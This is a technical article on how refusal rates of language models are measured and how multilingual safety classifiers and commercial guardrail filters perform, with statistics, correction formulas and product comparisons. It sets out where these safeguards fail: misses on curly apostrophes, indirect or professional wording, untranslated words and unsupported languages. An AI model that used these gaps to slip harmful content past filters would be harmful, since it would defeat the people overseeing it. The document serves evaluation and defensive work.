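These are difficult cases, so the table doesn't show how accurate the methods are on ordinary responses. But the first case is realistic, since at least 20 of the refusals that Kashif and colleagues collected from Llama 3.1, a 2024 model from Meta, used that wording. The longest list contains "I cannot" but not "I can't", so it misses this case.

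Researchers still use phrase lists partly because they are fast and predictable, and partly because they make it easier to compare a new refusal rate with older ones. The comparison becomes less reliable when each team adds its own phrases.

Liu and colleagues also use their list to steer the model. If a separate judge model classifies a request as unsafe, their method makes the listed phrases more likely at the start of the response. Their keyword check then looks for the same phrases, so a response that opened with "I'm sorry" but went on to give unsafe help would count as a refusal.

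### False alarms and unclear cases in English

Kashif and colleagues tested whether three small open models treat Americans and North Koreans differently, using prompts about people with various mental health conditions. They collected 360 responses about how the model would feel in a social situation and 360 about what action someone should take. In the first set, the detector flagged 67 responses, and a hand check confirmed 63 as refusals, a precision of 0.94.

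All 54 responses that began with a listed phrase were refusals, compared with 9 of the 13 that contained one later. The other four were substantive answers, each at least 495 characters long. A detector that checked only the opening would have avoided these four false alarms but missed nine refusals, 14% of the confirmed total.

This hand check covered only flagged responses, so it measured precision but not recall. The researchers also searched the unflagged responses for other refusal wording and found no refusals, but they didn't read a random sample. All the confirmed refusals came from Llama 3.1, so the same phrases may detect fewer refusals from a model that words them differently.

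String matching can also mistake sympathy for refusal. In *sudoLLM*, Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer medical and legal questions for authorized experts and refuse them for everyone else. They found string matching inadequate because it produced many false positives, such as a response that begins "I am sorry to hear about the discomfort you are feeling" and then gives advice. They don't report an error rate. The models also varied the wording of their refusals, even though the instructions gave them a fixed sentence to use.

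A phrase list that detects refusals on one subject can fail on another. Himmelreich's pattern for "consult a professional" makes sense for a moral dilemma, where such advice replaces an answer. In a medical test, it would flag helpful responses as refusals if they ended with the same advice.

Some responses are hard to classify even for a person. Himmelreich collected 1,000 responses from GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, to one of the dilemmas. Of these, 436 used refusal wording, but 299 of the 436 went on to discuss the dilemma. Counting all 436 gives a refusal rate of 43.6%, while counting only the 137 brief refusals gives 13.7%. Which rate is right depends on what the researcher means by a refusal, so a better phrase list can't resolve the difference.

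Disclaimers cause a similar problem. In the first set of responses from Kashif and colleagues, 36 opened by stating that the model is an AI and then answered the question. Of these, 28 were about Americans and 8 about North Koreans. Many phrase lists include "As an AI" or something similar. If a list flagged all 36 responses as well as the real refusals, the count would rise from 20 to 48 for Americans and from 43 to 51 for North Koreans. The refusal rates for the two groups would look nearly equal, although the models refused prompts about North Koreans more than twice as often.

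### Curly apostrophes

A phrase list typed with straight apostrophes misses "I can't" when a model writes it with a curly apostrophe (U+2019). Himmelreich found curly apostrophes that broke the patterns in 134 responses from o3, a 2025 reasoning model from OpenAI, but in none from GPT-4o. He converted them to straight apostrophes before searching, so they didn't affect his results. Without this step, the detector could have undercounted refusals from o3 but not those from GPT-4o. Himmelreich doesn't report how many of the 134 responses were refusals.

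In Kashif and colleagues' second set of responses, the detector found 91 refusals with apostrophe conversion and 71 without it. All 91 came from Llama 3.1, and the 20 missed without conversion were all responses to prompts about North Koreans.

| Prompts about | Llama 3.1 responses | Refusals found with conversion | Refusals found without conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Koreans | 60 | 58 | 38 |
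| Americans | 60 | 33 | 33 |
| **Ratio of refusal rates** | | **1.76** | **1.15** |

The unconverted apostrophes would have hidden most of the difference between the groups. The length rule also missed these refusals, presumably because the responses were longer than 50 characters.

Apostrophes can also cause false alarms. Kashif and colleagues checked the confirmed refusals from both sets against HurtLex, a lexicon of hateful and offensive words. The program split "I can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" was an entry in the lexicon, so it flagged all 154 refusals. Without that entry, it flagged 20.6% of the refusals in the first set and 25.3% in the second.

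### Refusal openings in other languages

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they designed their list for English. For other languages, they suggest collecting a small sample of refusals, finding the most common openings and keeping those that predict a refusal, but they didn't test this.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already used a similar procedure in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They sent three models harmful and harmless prompts in each language, then selected the most frequent first tokens that were distinctive of responses to the harmful prompts. A token is a unit of text that a model processes, sometimes only part of a word. The last column of the table shows the words or phrases these tokens probably begin.

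| Language | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Likely words or phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | I, As | I, It | I | "I cannot", "As an AI" |
| Chinese | 我 | 我, 很 | 我 | 我 (I), 很抱歉 (very sorry) |
| German | Es, Ich | Ich | Ich | *Es tut mir leid* (I'm sorry), *Ich* (I) |
| Thai | ขอ, ฉ | ฉัน | ฉ | ขออภัย (I apologize), ฉัน (I) |
| Yoruba | Mo | Mi, Emi | I | *Mo*, *Mi*, *Emi* (forms of "I") |
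| Japanese | 申し, 私は | 申し訳, 私は | 私は | 申し訳ありません (I'm sorry), 私は (I) |
| Russian | Я, И | Я, Из | Я | Я (I), Извините (sorry) |
| Korean | 죄 | 죄 | 저 | 죄송합니다 (I'm sorry), 저 (I) |

Refusal wording also differs between models in the same language. In Korean, the refusal token for Qwen and Gemma begins an apology, while Llama's means "I". A list based on Qwen's Korean refusals could miss most of Llama's. Llama's refusal token for Yoruba is the English "I", which may mean it refused some Yoruba prompts in English. A detector should therefore check for English phrases too, whatever the language of the prompt.

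These tokens are too short to use as a phrase list. German *Ich* also begins *Ich helfe dir gern* (I'm happy to help you), and Korean 죄 means "crime" or "sin". A substring search for 죄 would also flag 범죄, the usual word for crime. Wang and colleagues used the tokens to estimate how likely a model was to begin a refusal. To classify whole responses, they translated the responses into English and used a trained classifier.

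Comparing responses to harmful and harmless prompts can also select the wrong opening phrases. If a model often answers harmful prompts after a warning, its warnings will be distinctive of those prompts too. A speaker of the language therefore needs to label the sampled responses as refusals or answers before anyone extracts phrases. In languages where a model rarely refuses, collecting enough examples may take many prompts.

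Longer phrases avoid some false alarms, but translating an English list isn't enough because other languages arrange the words differently. In an example from Wang and colleagues, Gemma refuses in German with *Ich kann und werde dir dabei nicht helfen* (I can't and won't help you with that). Four words separate *kann* (can) from *nicht* (not), so a search for *ich kann nicht* misses it. A search for the French *je ne peux pas* (I cannot) likewise misses *je ne peux malheureusement pas* (I unfortunately cannot).

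In Japanese, the word for "cannot" may come at the end of a long sentence. One of Gemma's refusals begins with 私は (I) and describes the requested task before reaching できません (cannot). A detector that checks only the first few words would miss the refusal. Searching the whole response would find it, but would also flag an answer that explains what a tool cannot do.

Turkish expresses "cannot" inside the verb. *Yardımcı olamam*, *yardımcı olamıyorum* and *yardımcı olamayacağım* all mean "I can't help". The shared beginning, *yardımcı olam*, matches all three but not *yardımcı olabilirim* (I can help). Someone who knows the language can find such a pattern quickly, but translating "I can't help" once would usually give only one of the forms.

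### How unequal recall distorts a comparison

Suppose a model refuses 80% of requests in each of two languages. The detector's recall is 95% in language A and 60% in language B. Its specificity, the share of non-refusals it correctly passes, is 98% in both, so its false-positive rate is 2%.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| True refusal rate | 80% | 80% |
| Refusals found, as a share of all responses | 0.80 × 0.95 = 76.0% | 0.80 × 0.60 = 48.0% |
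| False alarms, as a share of all responses | 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.4% | 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.4% |
| Reported refusal rate | 76.4% | 48.4% |

The report would show a difference of 28 percentage points. A reader might conclude that the model's safety training works poorly in language B, although the model behaves the same in both languages.

If a researcher knows the detector's recall and specificity, the true rate can be calculated from the reported one. Let *p* be the true refusal rate, *m* the reported rate, *Se* the recall (also called sensitivity) and *Sp* the specificity. The reported rate is the sum of the refusals found and the false alarms:

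m = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

p = (m + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For language A, this is (0.764 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.744 / 0.93 = 0.80. For language B, it is (0.484 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.464 / 0.58 = 0.80. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The formula is accurate only if the recall and specificity apply to the responses being corrected. Using language A's recall for language B would give a corrected rate of 49.9%, hardly better than the uncorrected 48.4%. The values should also come from the same model and similar prompts, since models word their refusals differently and responses to medical questions more often use "sorry" to express sympathy.

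The apostrophe error shows why average recall isn't enough to correct the refusal rate for each group. If the 91 refusals found after conversion are the correct total, the detector without conversion had a recall of 78% overall, but 66% for prompts about North Koreans and 100% for those about Americans. Using the overall recall to correct both groups' rates, and assuming no false alarms, would give 81% for North Koreans and 71% for Americans, when the true rates were 97% and 55%. The correction would leave the ratio between the groups at 1.15 and raise the American rate, which was already correct.

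Measuring recall requires people to read responses that the detector didn't flag, and small samples give imprecise results. Suppose they label 50 refusals in language B and the detector finds 30 of them. Its recall is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 72%. The corrected refusal rate could then be anywhere from 66% to an impossible value above 100%. With 500 refusals and the same recall, the range narrows to about 75% to 87%. These ranges account only for uncertainty in the recall, not for sampling error in the reported rate or the specificity.

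The correction also fails if recall and specificity add up to 1, because the detector then flags refusals and non-refusals at the same rate. Even when the correction works, it adjusts only the overall rate and doesn't show which responses the detector labelled wrongly, so it can't repair a dataset from which someone has already removed the flagged responses.

### Trained refusal detectors

In *AFRIGUARD*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) trained a refusal detector for English and ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. Its F1 score was above 90 out of 100 on both the African-language and English data, while an existing multilingual detector scored below 70. The existing detector could read only short inputs and wasn't trained on African languages.

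The test set has about 1,000 prompts per language, based on scenarios that don't appear in the training data. But one model, xAI's Grok 3, wrote the responses in English, with instructions to refuse the unsafe prompts clearly and answer the safe ones. The researchers then used Google Translate to produce the African-language versions, which annotators reviewed. Refusals from one model following these instructions are probably more uniform than refusals from many models, so the detector may do worse on refusals that other models write directly in Hausa or Yoruba.

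An F1 score also isn't enough to correct a measured refusal rate for the detector's errors. If half the test responses are refusals, a detector with an F1 of 90 could have 90% recall and 90% specificity, or 82% recall and 100% specificity. For a model that refuses 80% of requests, the first detector would give a refusal rate of 74% and the second about 66%. Anyone using a trained detector to compare languages needs its recall and specificity in each language.

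Azime and colleagues also found many responses that neither refused nor helped because the text was garbled, incomplete or irrelevant. They call this "incidental non-assistance". An LLM judge gave Llama 3.1 8B an average linguistic score of 8.4 out of 100 in the African languages, compared with 74.1 in English. A detector with only two labels has to count garbled text either as a refusal, which makes the model look safer than it is, or as an answer, which makes it look as if it had complied. A third label for these responses avoids both errors.

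### LLM judges and their limits

An LLM judge can use the whole response to distinguish "I'm sorry to hear that" from "I'm sorry, but I can't help". Saha and colleagues replaced string matching with DeepSeek V3, a model from a Chinese company, and asked it to judge, yes or no, whether each response was a refusal. Their instructions covered some unclear cases; for example, an attempt to answer counted as a non-refusal even if the answer was wrong.

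Using a language model to judge responses costs more than matching them against a phrase list. Because of the cost, Azime and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, assess responses from only ten models, with 2,500 responses from each. They also had people check a sample, but didn't analyse in detail how closely the judge, the trained detector and the human labels agreed.

A judge may refuse to label items because the material can be harmful. Azime and colleagues saw this in some of the models they considered as judges. In SomaliBench, a Somali-language test, the judge declined 34 of 800 items. If a judge labels 400 of the remaining 766 items as refusals, the refusal rate is 50.0% if the missing verdicts count as non-refusals, 52.2% if the researcher drops them and 54.3% if they count as refusals. Dropping them gives an accurate rate only if the judge is as likely to decline to label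 a refusal as an answer, which is unlikely if it declines to read harmful answers.

The results also depend on what the judge is asked. Kashif and colleagues asked four judges whether responses, including the 154 confirmed refusals, were biased. Llama 3.1 flagged 17 of the refusals, and in ten of those cases it identified the refusal itself as the harm. Mistral flagged only one. None of the judges could detect that the model refused one group more often, because each verdict covered a single response. Measuring that difference requires labeling refusals separately and comparing their rates across groups.

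A judge's accuracy can also vary by language. In a study of Indic languages, agreement between the judge and native speakers fell to 0.56 in Telugu, on a scale where 1 is full agreement. A judge that works well in English can therefore distort a comparison between languages, as a phrase list can. The same correction applies if native speakers have labelled enough responses in each language to measure the judge's recall and specificity.

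## Trained safety classifiers in languages other than English

A trained safety classifier can flag a threat that contains no listed word, and it doesn't need an entry for every inflected form. Replacing a word list with a classifier therefore removes many matching errors. However, a classifier still works best on the languages and kinds of text that its developers trained it on.

### From characters to a label

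A classifier first splits a text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token to a list of numbers, which the layers of the model adjust according to the surrounding tokens. There are two common ways to get a label from the result. Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, added a final layer to the multilingual language model XLM-R that sorts each text into "safe" or "unsafe". Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *SingGuard*, instead trained a model to write "safe" or "unsafe" at the start of its answer. They calculate its confidence from the probabilities of the two words:

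confidence = p(chosen label) / (p(safe) + p(unsafe))

If "unsafe" has a probability of 0.6 and "safe" 0.2, the confidence is 0.75. In one mode, the model keeps its first label if the confidence reaches a set threshold. Otherwise, it writes out its reasoning before giving a final label.

The machine's locale doesn't normally affect tokenization, but many differences between characters do. A tokenizer that preserves case may split "KILL" and "kill" into different tokens. Some tokenizers apply NFC or NFKC first and others don't normalize, so differences such as the two encodings of é or the Arabic and Persian kaf may remain. The classifier may still give both spellings the same label if it learned from its training data that they mean the same thing, but this isn't guaranteed.

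Tokenizers also split text in some languages into more pieces than in others. Bansal and Mishra give this as the reason for their classifier's weaker results in Icelandic, which has many inflected forms. Across six test sets, the larger version had an average F1 of 82.6 out of 100 in Icelandic and 86.3 in English. The explanation is plausible, but a poor translation of the test sets into Icelandic would also lower the score. The script itself seems to matter little, since the same classifier averages 84.9 across six less-resourced languages usually written in Latin letters and 84.6 across five written in other scripts.

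### Scripts and words as false signals

A classifier can learn to treat a script as a sign of harm if its training data is unbalanced. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a prompt classifier from the company Astroware AI. For an early version, the developers translated only the harmful prompts into other languages. This version rated harmless sentences in non-Latin scripts as almost certainly unsafe, including the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". When trained on English alone, the classifier missed far more harmful prompts in translation than in English.

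The developers fixed this by translating both harmful prompts and harmless ones on the same subjects. The final training data covers 46 languages, with both kinds of prompt in each. They also varied the case and formatting of both kinds so that capitals alone wouldn't count as a sign of danger.

Individual words can mislead a classifier too. If every training prompt containing "firearm" is harmful, the classifier learns to flag the word and will block a question about gun law. A blocklist can make the same mistake, but a classifier has no entry that someone can find and delete. HaloGuard's paired prompts address this by using the same sensitive words for both harmful and legitimate purposes.

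### Training on translated data

Few languages have large collections of labelled harmful and harmless prompts, so developers often translate English ones. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGuard*, did this for 17 languages, including English:

1. They took WildGuardMix, an English collection of prompts and responses, and used several models to label the type of harm in each item.
2. They translated the training items with two open translation models and the test items with GPT-4o.
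3. They copied the English labels to the translations.
4. They added real multilingual conversations with chatbots, which GPT-4o labelled.
5. They trained existing language models on the resulting 1.91 million examples.

The test items became PolyGuardPrompts, a set of 29,000 prompts and responses. On its prompts, the best PolyGuard model had an F1 of 0.87, against 0.68 for Llama Guard 3. But PolyGuardPrompts comes from the same English collection as most of PolyGuard's training data, which favours PolyGuard. On XSafety, a test set from another team, the same model scored 0.72 in English and 0.35 on the multilingual part. The other open models' scores also fell by nearly half or more.

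Copying labels from English text to its translation is risky because translation can weaken a threat or make a harmless phrase sound harmful. Kumar and colleagues had three people check each of 50 items per language. The majority verdicts on the English text and its translation agreed almost completely (0.94 out of 1), so translation rarely changed the label in this sample. Agreement between individual annotators was only 0.46, so they often disagreed about what was harmful.

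Translation can also introduce mislabelled data. When the HaloGuard developers asked models to translate harmful prompts, some models refused in the target language. The developers searched for English refusal phrases and so missed one such refusal in Swahili, which entered the data labelled as a harmless prompt. They then switched to a detector that compares meanings across languages.

Checking individual translations can't reveal what is missing from the whole collection. A local insult or political allusion that no English prompt contains won't appear in any translation. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *BABELSAFE* that translated data often loses expressions and cultural meanings that matter for judging safety.

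### Transfer from selected languages

CREST covers 100 languages but uses training data in only 13. Bansal and Mishra translated one set of prompts into all 100 languages and ran the translations through XLM-R. They averaged XLM-R's outputs for each language and sorted the languages into eight groups with similar averages. They chose one or two widely used languages from each group, translated an English safety dataset into them and trained the classifier on all 13 versions. For the other 87 languages, they relied on the similarities between languages that XLM-R had already learned.

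A classifier trained only on Hindi did about as well in Assamese and Sindhi as classifiers trained on those languages. Its F1 was 83.9 in Assamese, compared with 84.7 for the classifier trained on Assamese, and 86.1 in Sindhi, compared with 85.6 for the one trained on Sindhi. Choosing a related training language helped more in some language groups than in others. Training on Hindi beat training on Chinese by 3.6 points across six Indic languages, but Chinese beat Hindi by only 0.8 points across six East and Southeast Asian languages.

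The main weakness is that nearly all these scores come from machine-translated test sets. They show that the classifier recognizes English prompts translated into Assamese, which may differ from what Assamese speakers write. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a test set with examples and labels that reflect local cultures, the larger CREST model had an F1 of 56.8, below the smaller CREST model (69.4) and the best PolyGuard model in the comparison (75.7). Bansal and Mishra acknowledge that this result illustrates the limits of translated data.

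### Translating the input first

Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), in *X-Guard*, built translation into the filter. One model translates the message, then a second model, with 3 billion parameters, evaluates the translation and explains its verdict. This design lets the second model specialize in one language, and lets a moderator who doesn't know the original language read the text it evaluated. They also built a dataset of 5 million examples in 132 languages.

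The weakness of this approach is the second model's reliance on the translation. If the translator left the German word *Gift* (poison) unchanged, an English classifier would interpret it as the English word for a present. Slang, misspellings and mixed languages, all common in chat, are likely to cause more such errors. Translating each message also adds a delay. Bansal and Mishra criticize X-Guard for depending on inaccurate translations or synthetic data, although their own classifier was also trained on machine translations.

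### PolyGuardPrompts and RTP-LX

Bai and colleagues tested a range of classifiers on translated prompts and on RTP-LX, another multilingual test set. Some that did well on the translated prompts missed most of the toxic prompts in RTP-LX. One of the classifiers tested, Qwen3Guard, has a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe, which its strict setting counts as unsafe and its loose setting counts as safe.

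The false-positive rates in the table are derived from the accuracy, precision and recall that Bai and colleagues report. Those figures also imply that about 43% of the prompts in PolyGuardPrompts are harmful, compared with 75% in RTP-LX.

| Classifier | Test set | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | PolyGuardPrompts | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 3% |
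| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | RTP-LX | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 3% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | PolyGuardPrompts | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 9% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | RTP-LX | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 29% |
| Granite Guardian | PolyGuardPrompts | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 15% |
| Granite Guardian | RTP-LX | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 61% |
| SingGuard-8B | PolyGuardPrompts | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 10% |
| SingGuard-8B | RTP-LX | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 19% |

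In the loose setting, Qwen3Guard has its highest precision on RTP-LX, where it misses 65% of the toxic prompts. A classifier that flags only the clearest cases can have high precision while missing most of the others.

High precision can also hide false alarms when most of the test set is harmful. Granite Guardian has a precision of 0.83 on RTP-LX even though it flags 61% of the harmless prompts, because the test has three toxic prompts for every harmless one. In a service where 5% of messages were harmful, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 0.07. Ordinary messages are probably easier to recognize as harmless than the harmless prompts in a toxicity test, so precision in a real service might be higher.

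Moving from the loose to the strict setting raises Qwen3Guard's recall on RTP-LX from 0.35 to 0.83. The model had therefore labelled nearly half the toxic prompts "controversial" rather than safe. Much of its low score comes from the loose setting not counting "controversial" prompts as unsafe, and only part of it can come from poor understanding of other languages.

The two test sets also contain different kinds of text. PolyGuardPrompts consists of translated messages to chatbots, many of which are harmful because of what the user asks for. Bai and colleagues describe RTP-LX as real-world toxic prompts collected in multiple languages. These may contain insults and slang that a translator working from English wouldn't produce. Kumar and colleagues add that RTP-LX prompts are shorter, so a classifier has less context.

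Comparing English and multilingual results on RTP-LX helps separate the effect of the language from that of the content. Kumar and colleagues report these F1 scores:

| Classifier | English RTP-LX | Multilingual RTP-LX |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| DuoGuard | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| MD-Judge | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| PolyGuard (Qwen2.5) | 0.91 | 0.83 |

Llama Guard 3 scores poorly even in English, so its low scores are mostly due to this kind of content. DuoGuard and MD-Judge do well in English but lose about half their score on the multilingual prompts, which suggests that the problem is language. More training data in other languages would help these two, but Llama Guard 3 would probably also need a different definition of unsafe text.

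Scores from different papers are hard to combine. Zhao and colleagues give Qwen3Guard-8B an F1 of 0.79 on RTP-LX, which falls between the loose and strict results from Bai and colleagues. They report 0.64 for Llama Guard 3, while both other teams found 0.45. Zhao and colleagues may have used a different selection of prompts.

### Test prompts written from local rules

Zhao and colleagues built BabelSafe to avoid translation. They collected 17 regulatory sources on AI from 13 jurisdictions, and GPT-5 extracted rules from each in its original language. Language models then wrote prompts and responses directly in 13 language settings, including Arabic, Japanese, Turkish and two varieties of French. Five models labelled each item, and the researchers kept only those on which at least four agreed. Human annotators who checked a sample agreed with the labels 81.6% of the time.

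The simplest prompts either clearly break a rule or clearly follow it. In a harder set, the prompts that break a rule are disguised in professional or bureaucratic language, and the harmless ones mention dangerous subjects for legitimate reasons. The table shows six of the 13 systems tested.

| Classifier | Simple: recall | Simple: false-positive rate | Harder: recall | Harder: false-positive rate |
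|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabelGuard-7B | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.19 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| BabelGuard-1.5B | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

This comparison favours three of the models. Zhao and colleagues trained both BabelGuard models on other BabelSafe prompts, and gave BabelGuard-7B and gpt-oss-safeguard the relevant rule with each prompt. The other classifiers used their own definitions of unsafe text, which may not cover everything a national regulation prohibits.

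The low scores show that a general classifier can miss nearly all violations of a local rule, so a company that has to enforce one shouldn't rely on such a classifier alone. They don't show that Qwen3Guard fails to understand Turkish or Japanese, because the averages include English and combine the effects of language, unfamiliar rules and indirect wording.

Models wrote BabelSafe's prompts, so the prompts, like translated test sets, may lack the misspellings, slang and mixed languages of real messages.

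### The language of the policy

Some classifiers read a policy along with each text, which lets a company change the rules without retraining the model. The verdict may depend on the language of the policy as well as the language of the text. Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* tests this with English and Farsi (Persian).

The researchers wrote 30 questions that asylum seekers or officials might ask a chatbot, each in English and Farsi. Three chatbots answered all 60 prompts. Three guardrails then assessed every answer twice, once with the policy in English and once with it in Farsi. FlowJudge and Glider used five-point scales, and the researchers counted a discrepancy if a guardrail's two scores for an answer differed by at least two points. GPT-5-nano, a general language model from OpenAI, gave only a pass or fail, so any change counted.

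| Guardrail | Gemini 2.5 Flash answers | GPT-4o answers | Mistral Small answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowJudge | 0 of 60 | 2 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
| Glider | 22 of 60 | 24 of 60 | 32 of 60 |
| GPT-5-nano, average of three runs | 6 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

FlowJudge may have been consistent only because it was lenient. It rated almost everything highly, including Farsi answers from Mistral Small that a human annotator scored more than a point lower on average. Glider was stricter than the annotator under both policies, but its scores were usually closer to the annotator's with the English policy.

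Writing the policy in English didn't always produce better verdicts. GPT-5-nano marked 11 of Mistral Small's 30 English answers as failing under the English policy and three under the Farsi policy, while the annotator marked none as failing.

The sample is small and covers one subject. FlowJudge and Glider also ran only once on each combination, so some discrepancies may be ordinary variation between runs. Repeating each assessment with the same policy would show how much of the difference is random. Glider's rate of 43% across all the answers is still high enough that a company should test a translated policy before using it.

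### Using classifiers and word lists together

Classifiers and word lists have different strengths.

| | Word list | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen wording | misses it unless it contains a listed form | may catch it if the training data prepared the model for it |
| Cost | a fast lookup on an ordinary processor | usually a graphics processor, with a noticeable delay for large models |
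| Explanation | the matching entry | a score or category, sometimes with written reasons |
| Unsupported language | usually finds nothing | still returns a verdict, which may be unreliable |
| New rule | add an entry | retrain the model or change its written policy |

Written explanations can slow a classifier down. SingGuard takes 0.43 seconds per item when it gives only a label and a category, and 7.28 seconds when it first checks each rule in writing. CREST is much smaller, and Bansal and Mishra report that it runs over ten times as fast as large guardrails, but it returns only a safe or unsafe label.

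The reasons a classifier generates for its decisions can also be wrong. In the Mozilla.ai test, Glider's output faulted an answer for misusing names that weren't in it. The researchers found made-up details like this more often when the policy or the conversation was in Farsi. A blocklist entry provides less explanation, but it is always the actual cause of the match.

Safety classifiers don't always apply a rule newly added to their written policy. Bai and colleagues tested SingGuard on 500 items that became unsafe only because of a newly added rule. In its slowest mode, it labelled 57% of them correctly, compared with 38% for a general model of similar size.

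A word list may be more useful than a trained classifier in a language the classifier doesn't support. For example, PolyGuard's 17 languages don't include Turkish, but it will still label Turkish messages without warning that the labels are unreliable. A Turkish speaker can write a short blocklist in an afternoon and test it.

There are two main ways to combine a keyword list with a classifier. A system can block a message if either one flags it, which catches more harmful text but also produces the false alarms of both. It can instead use the list to select messages for the classifier and block only those that both flag, as O'Brien and colleagues did with training data. This reduces false alarms and the cost of running the classifier, but harmful messages that the list misses never reach the classifier.

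Suppose a list catches 40% of harmful messages and flags 1% of harmless ones, while a classifier catches 75% and flags 3%. If their errors are independent, the two arrangements give these results:

| Block when | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| either flags the message | 1 − 0.60 × 0.25 = 85% | 1 − 0.99 × 0.97 = 4.0% |
| both flag the message | 0.40 × 0.75 = 30% | 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.03% |

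In practice, the keyword list and the classifier will make some of the same errors. An indirectly worded threat contains no listed word and is also harder for the classifier to detect, so flagging a message when either one is triggered will usually catch less than 85% of threats. A harmless message with an alarming word may trigger both, so flagging a message only when both are triggered will usually leave a false alarm rate above 0.03%.

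For a chat service, the first arrangement works best with a short list of terms that are nearly always harmful in the language being filtered. Messages with ambiguous words can go to the classifier, which should receive the original text instead of the matching key, because the key lacks capitals and other details found in the classifier's training data.

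## How deployed filters differ by product and setting

Many companies buy or install a filter instead of writing one. The vendor's documentation usually lists size limits and supported languages but seldom explains how the software handles capitals, accents and word boundaries. The filter's results can also depend on where it runs and how it is configured.

### What the documentation states

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers both word lists and trained classifiers in Bedrock Guardrails, its filter service for language models. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* explains the word lists, and *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives the languages for each type of filter. Microsoft Foundry also offers both. NVIDIA's *Content Safety* describes NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding checks around a model. LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards requests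 to different models, and Protect AI's LLM Guard each include an open-source keyword scanner.

| Filter | Matching method | Stated languages | Case and normalization | Left unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock word filter | exact match, phrases of up to three words | English, French, Spanish | not stated | whether an entry matches inside a longer word |
| Bedrock content filter, Standard tier | trained model | 84 languages and script variants | not stated | error rates for each language |
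| Foundry block list | exact match or regular expression | English for the prebuilt profanity list, none for custom lists | not stated | what \w and \b match in other scripts |
| Foundry classifiers | trained models | eight | not stated | error rates for each language |
| NeMo Guardrails | safety model chosen by the developer, with a keyword search to read its verdict | nine, for refusal messages | not stated | the order of the keyword checks |
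| LiteLLM | whole word for single words, substring for phrases | none | ignores case, normalization not stated | how it finds word boundaries |
| LLM Guard | whole word or substring | no language setting in its example | case is optional, no normalization setting in its example | how whole-word mode treats text without spaces |

"Exact match" could mean that an entry must equal a whole word, or that it can also match inside a longer one. The term also doesn't specify whether "kill" matches "KILL". In Cloudera's *Content filters in Guardrails*, an administrator chooses whether each keyword is case-sensitive. A banned-word checker from Guardrails AI uses fuzzy matching instead, which has the drawbacks for short words described earlier.

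### Amazon Bedrock

The Standard-tier content filters cover 84 languages and script variants, including Turkish, Thai and Hindi. The word filters cover only English, French and Spanish. The Classic tier, an alternative to Standard, limits the content filters to the same three languages, so a Turkish chat service that chose it would have no supported filter for harmful text.

In the Standard tier, AWS has tuned and tested the models for 17 of the listed language entries, including Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and Vietnamese. It has only tested them for others, including all three languages that the word filter supports. The tier's filter for denied topics, which blocks subjects that the customer describes, covers 100 entries. That is 16 more than the content filters cover, and the additional entries include Amharic, Hausa and Hindi in Latin letters.

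AWS recommends testing the intended languages and warns that "Guardrails are ineffective with languages that aren't supported." This makes sense for a trained model but is less clear for a custom word list, since exact string matching doesn't depend on the language. A Turkish entry may well work in the word filter, at least in the exact spelling entered, but AWS doesn't promise this.

A custom word list on AWS can hold 10,000 items, which is ample for English, but a Turkish list with ten forms of each noun would reach the limit at 1,000 nouns. AWS also supplies a profanity list and continually updates it, so a message that passed last month may be blocked today even if the customer has changed nothing.

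### Microsoft Foundry

In Foundry, each block list can hold up to 10,000 terms of up to 1,000 characters each, according to Microsoft. An entry can be a regular expression, which saves space in languages with many word forms. If the software searches inside words, the pattern kana[td] would catch all ten forms of the Turkish word for "wing" in the earlier table. It would also catch *Kanada* if it ignored case. The only ready-made list Microsoft mentions covers English profanity.

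Microsoft's related service, Azure AI Content Safety, has different limits. It allows up to 10,000 terms across all of a customer's lists but only 128 characters per term, so a long pattern from Foundry wouldn't fit. According to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*, the service has no built-in term list.

Microsoft trained and tested the classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It says they can work in many other languages, but accuracy and false-positive rates may vary. In a post about the service's text moderation, Microsoft said it had trained the model on more than 100 languages but designed it to support only the same eight. Based on either account, a customer with Turkish users can expect the classifier to return a verdict but can't tell how often it will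 be right.

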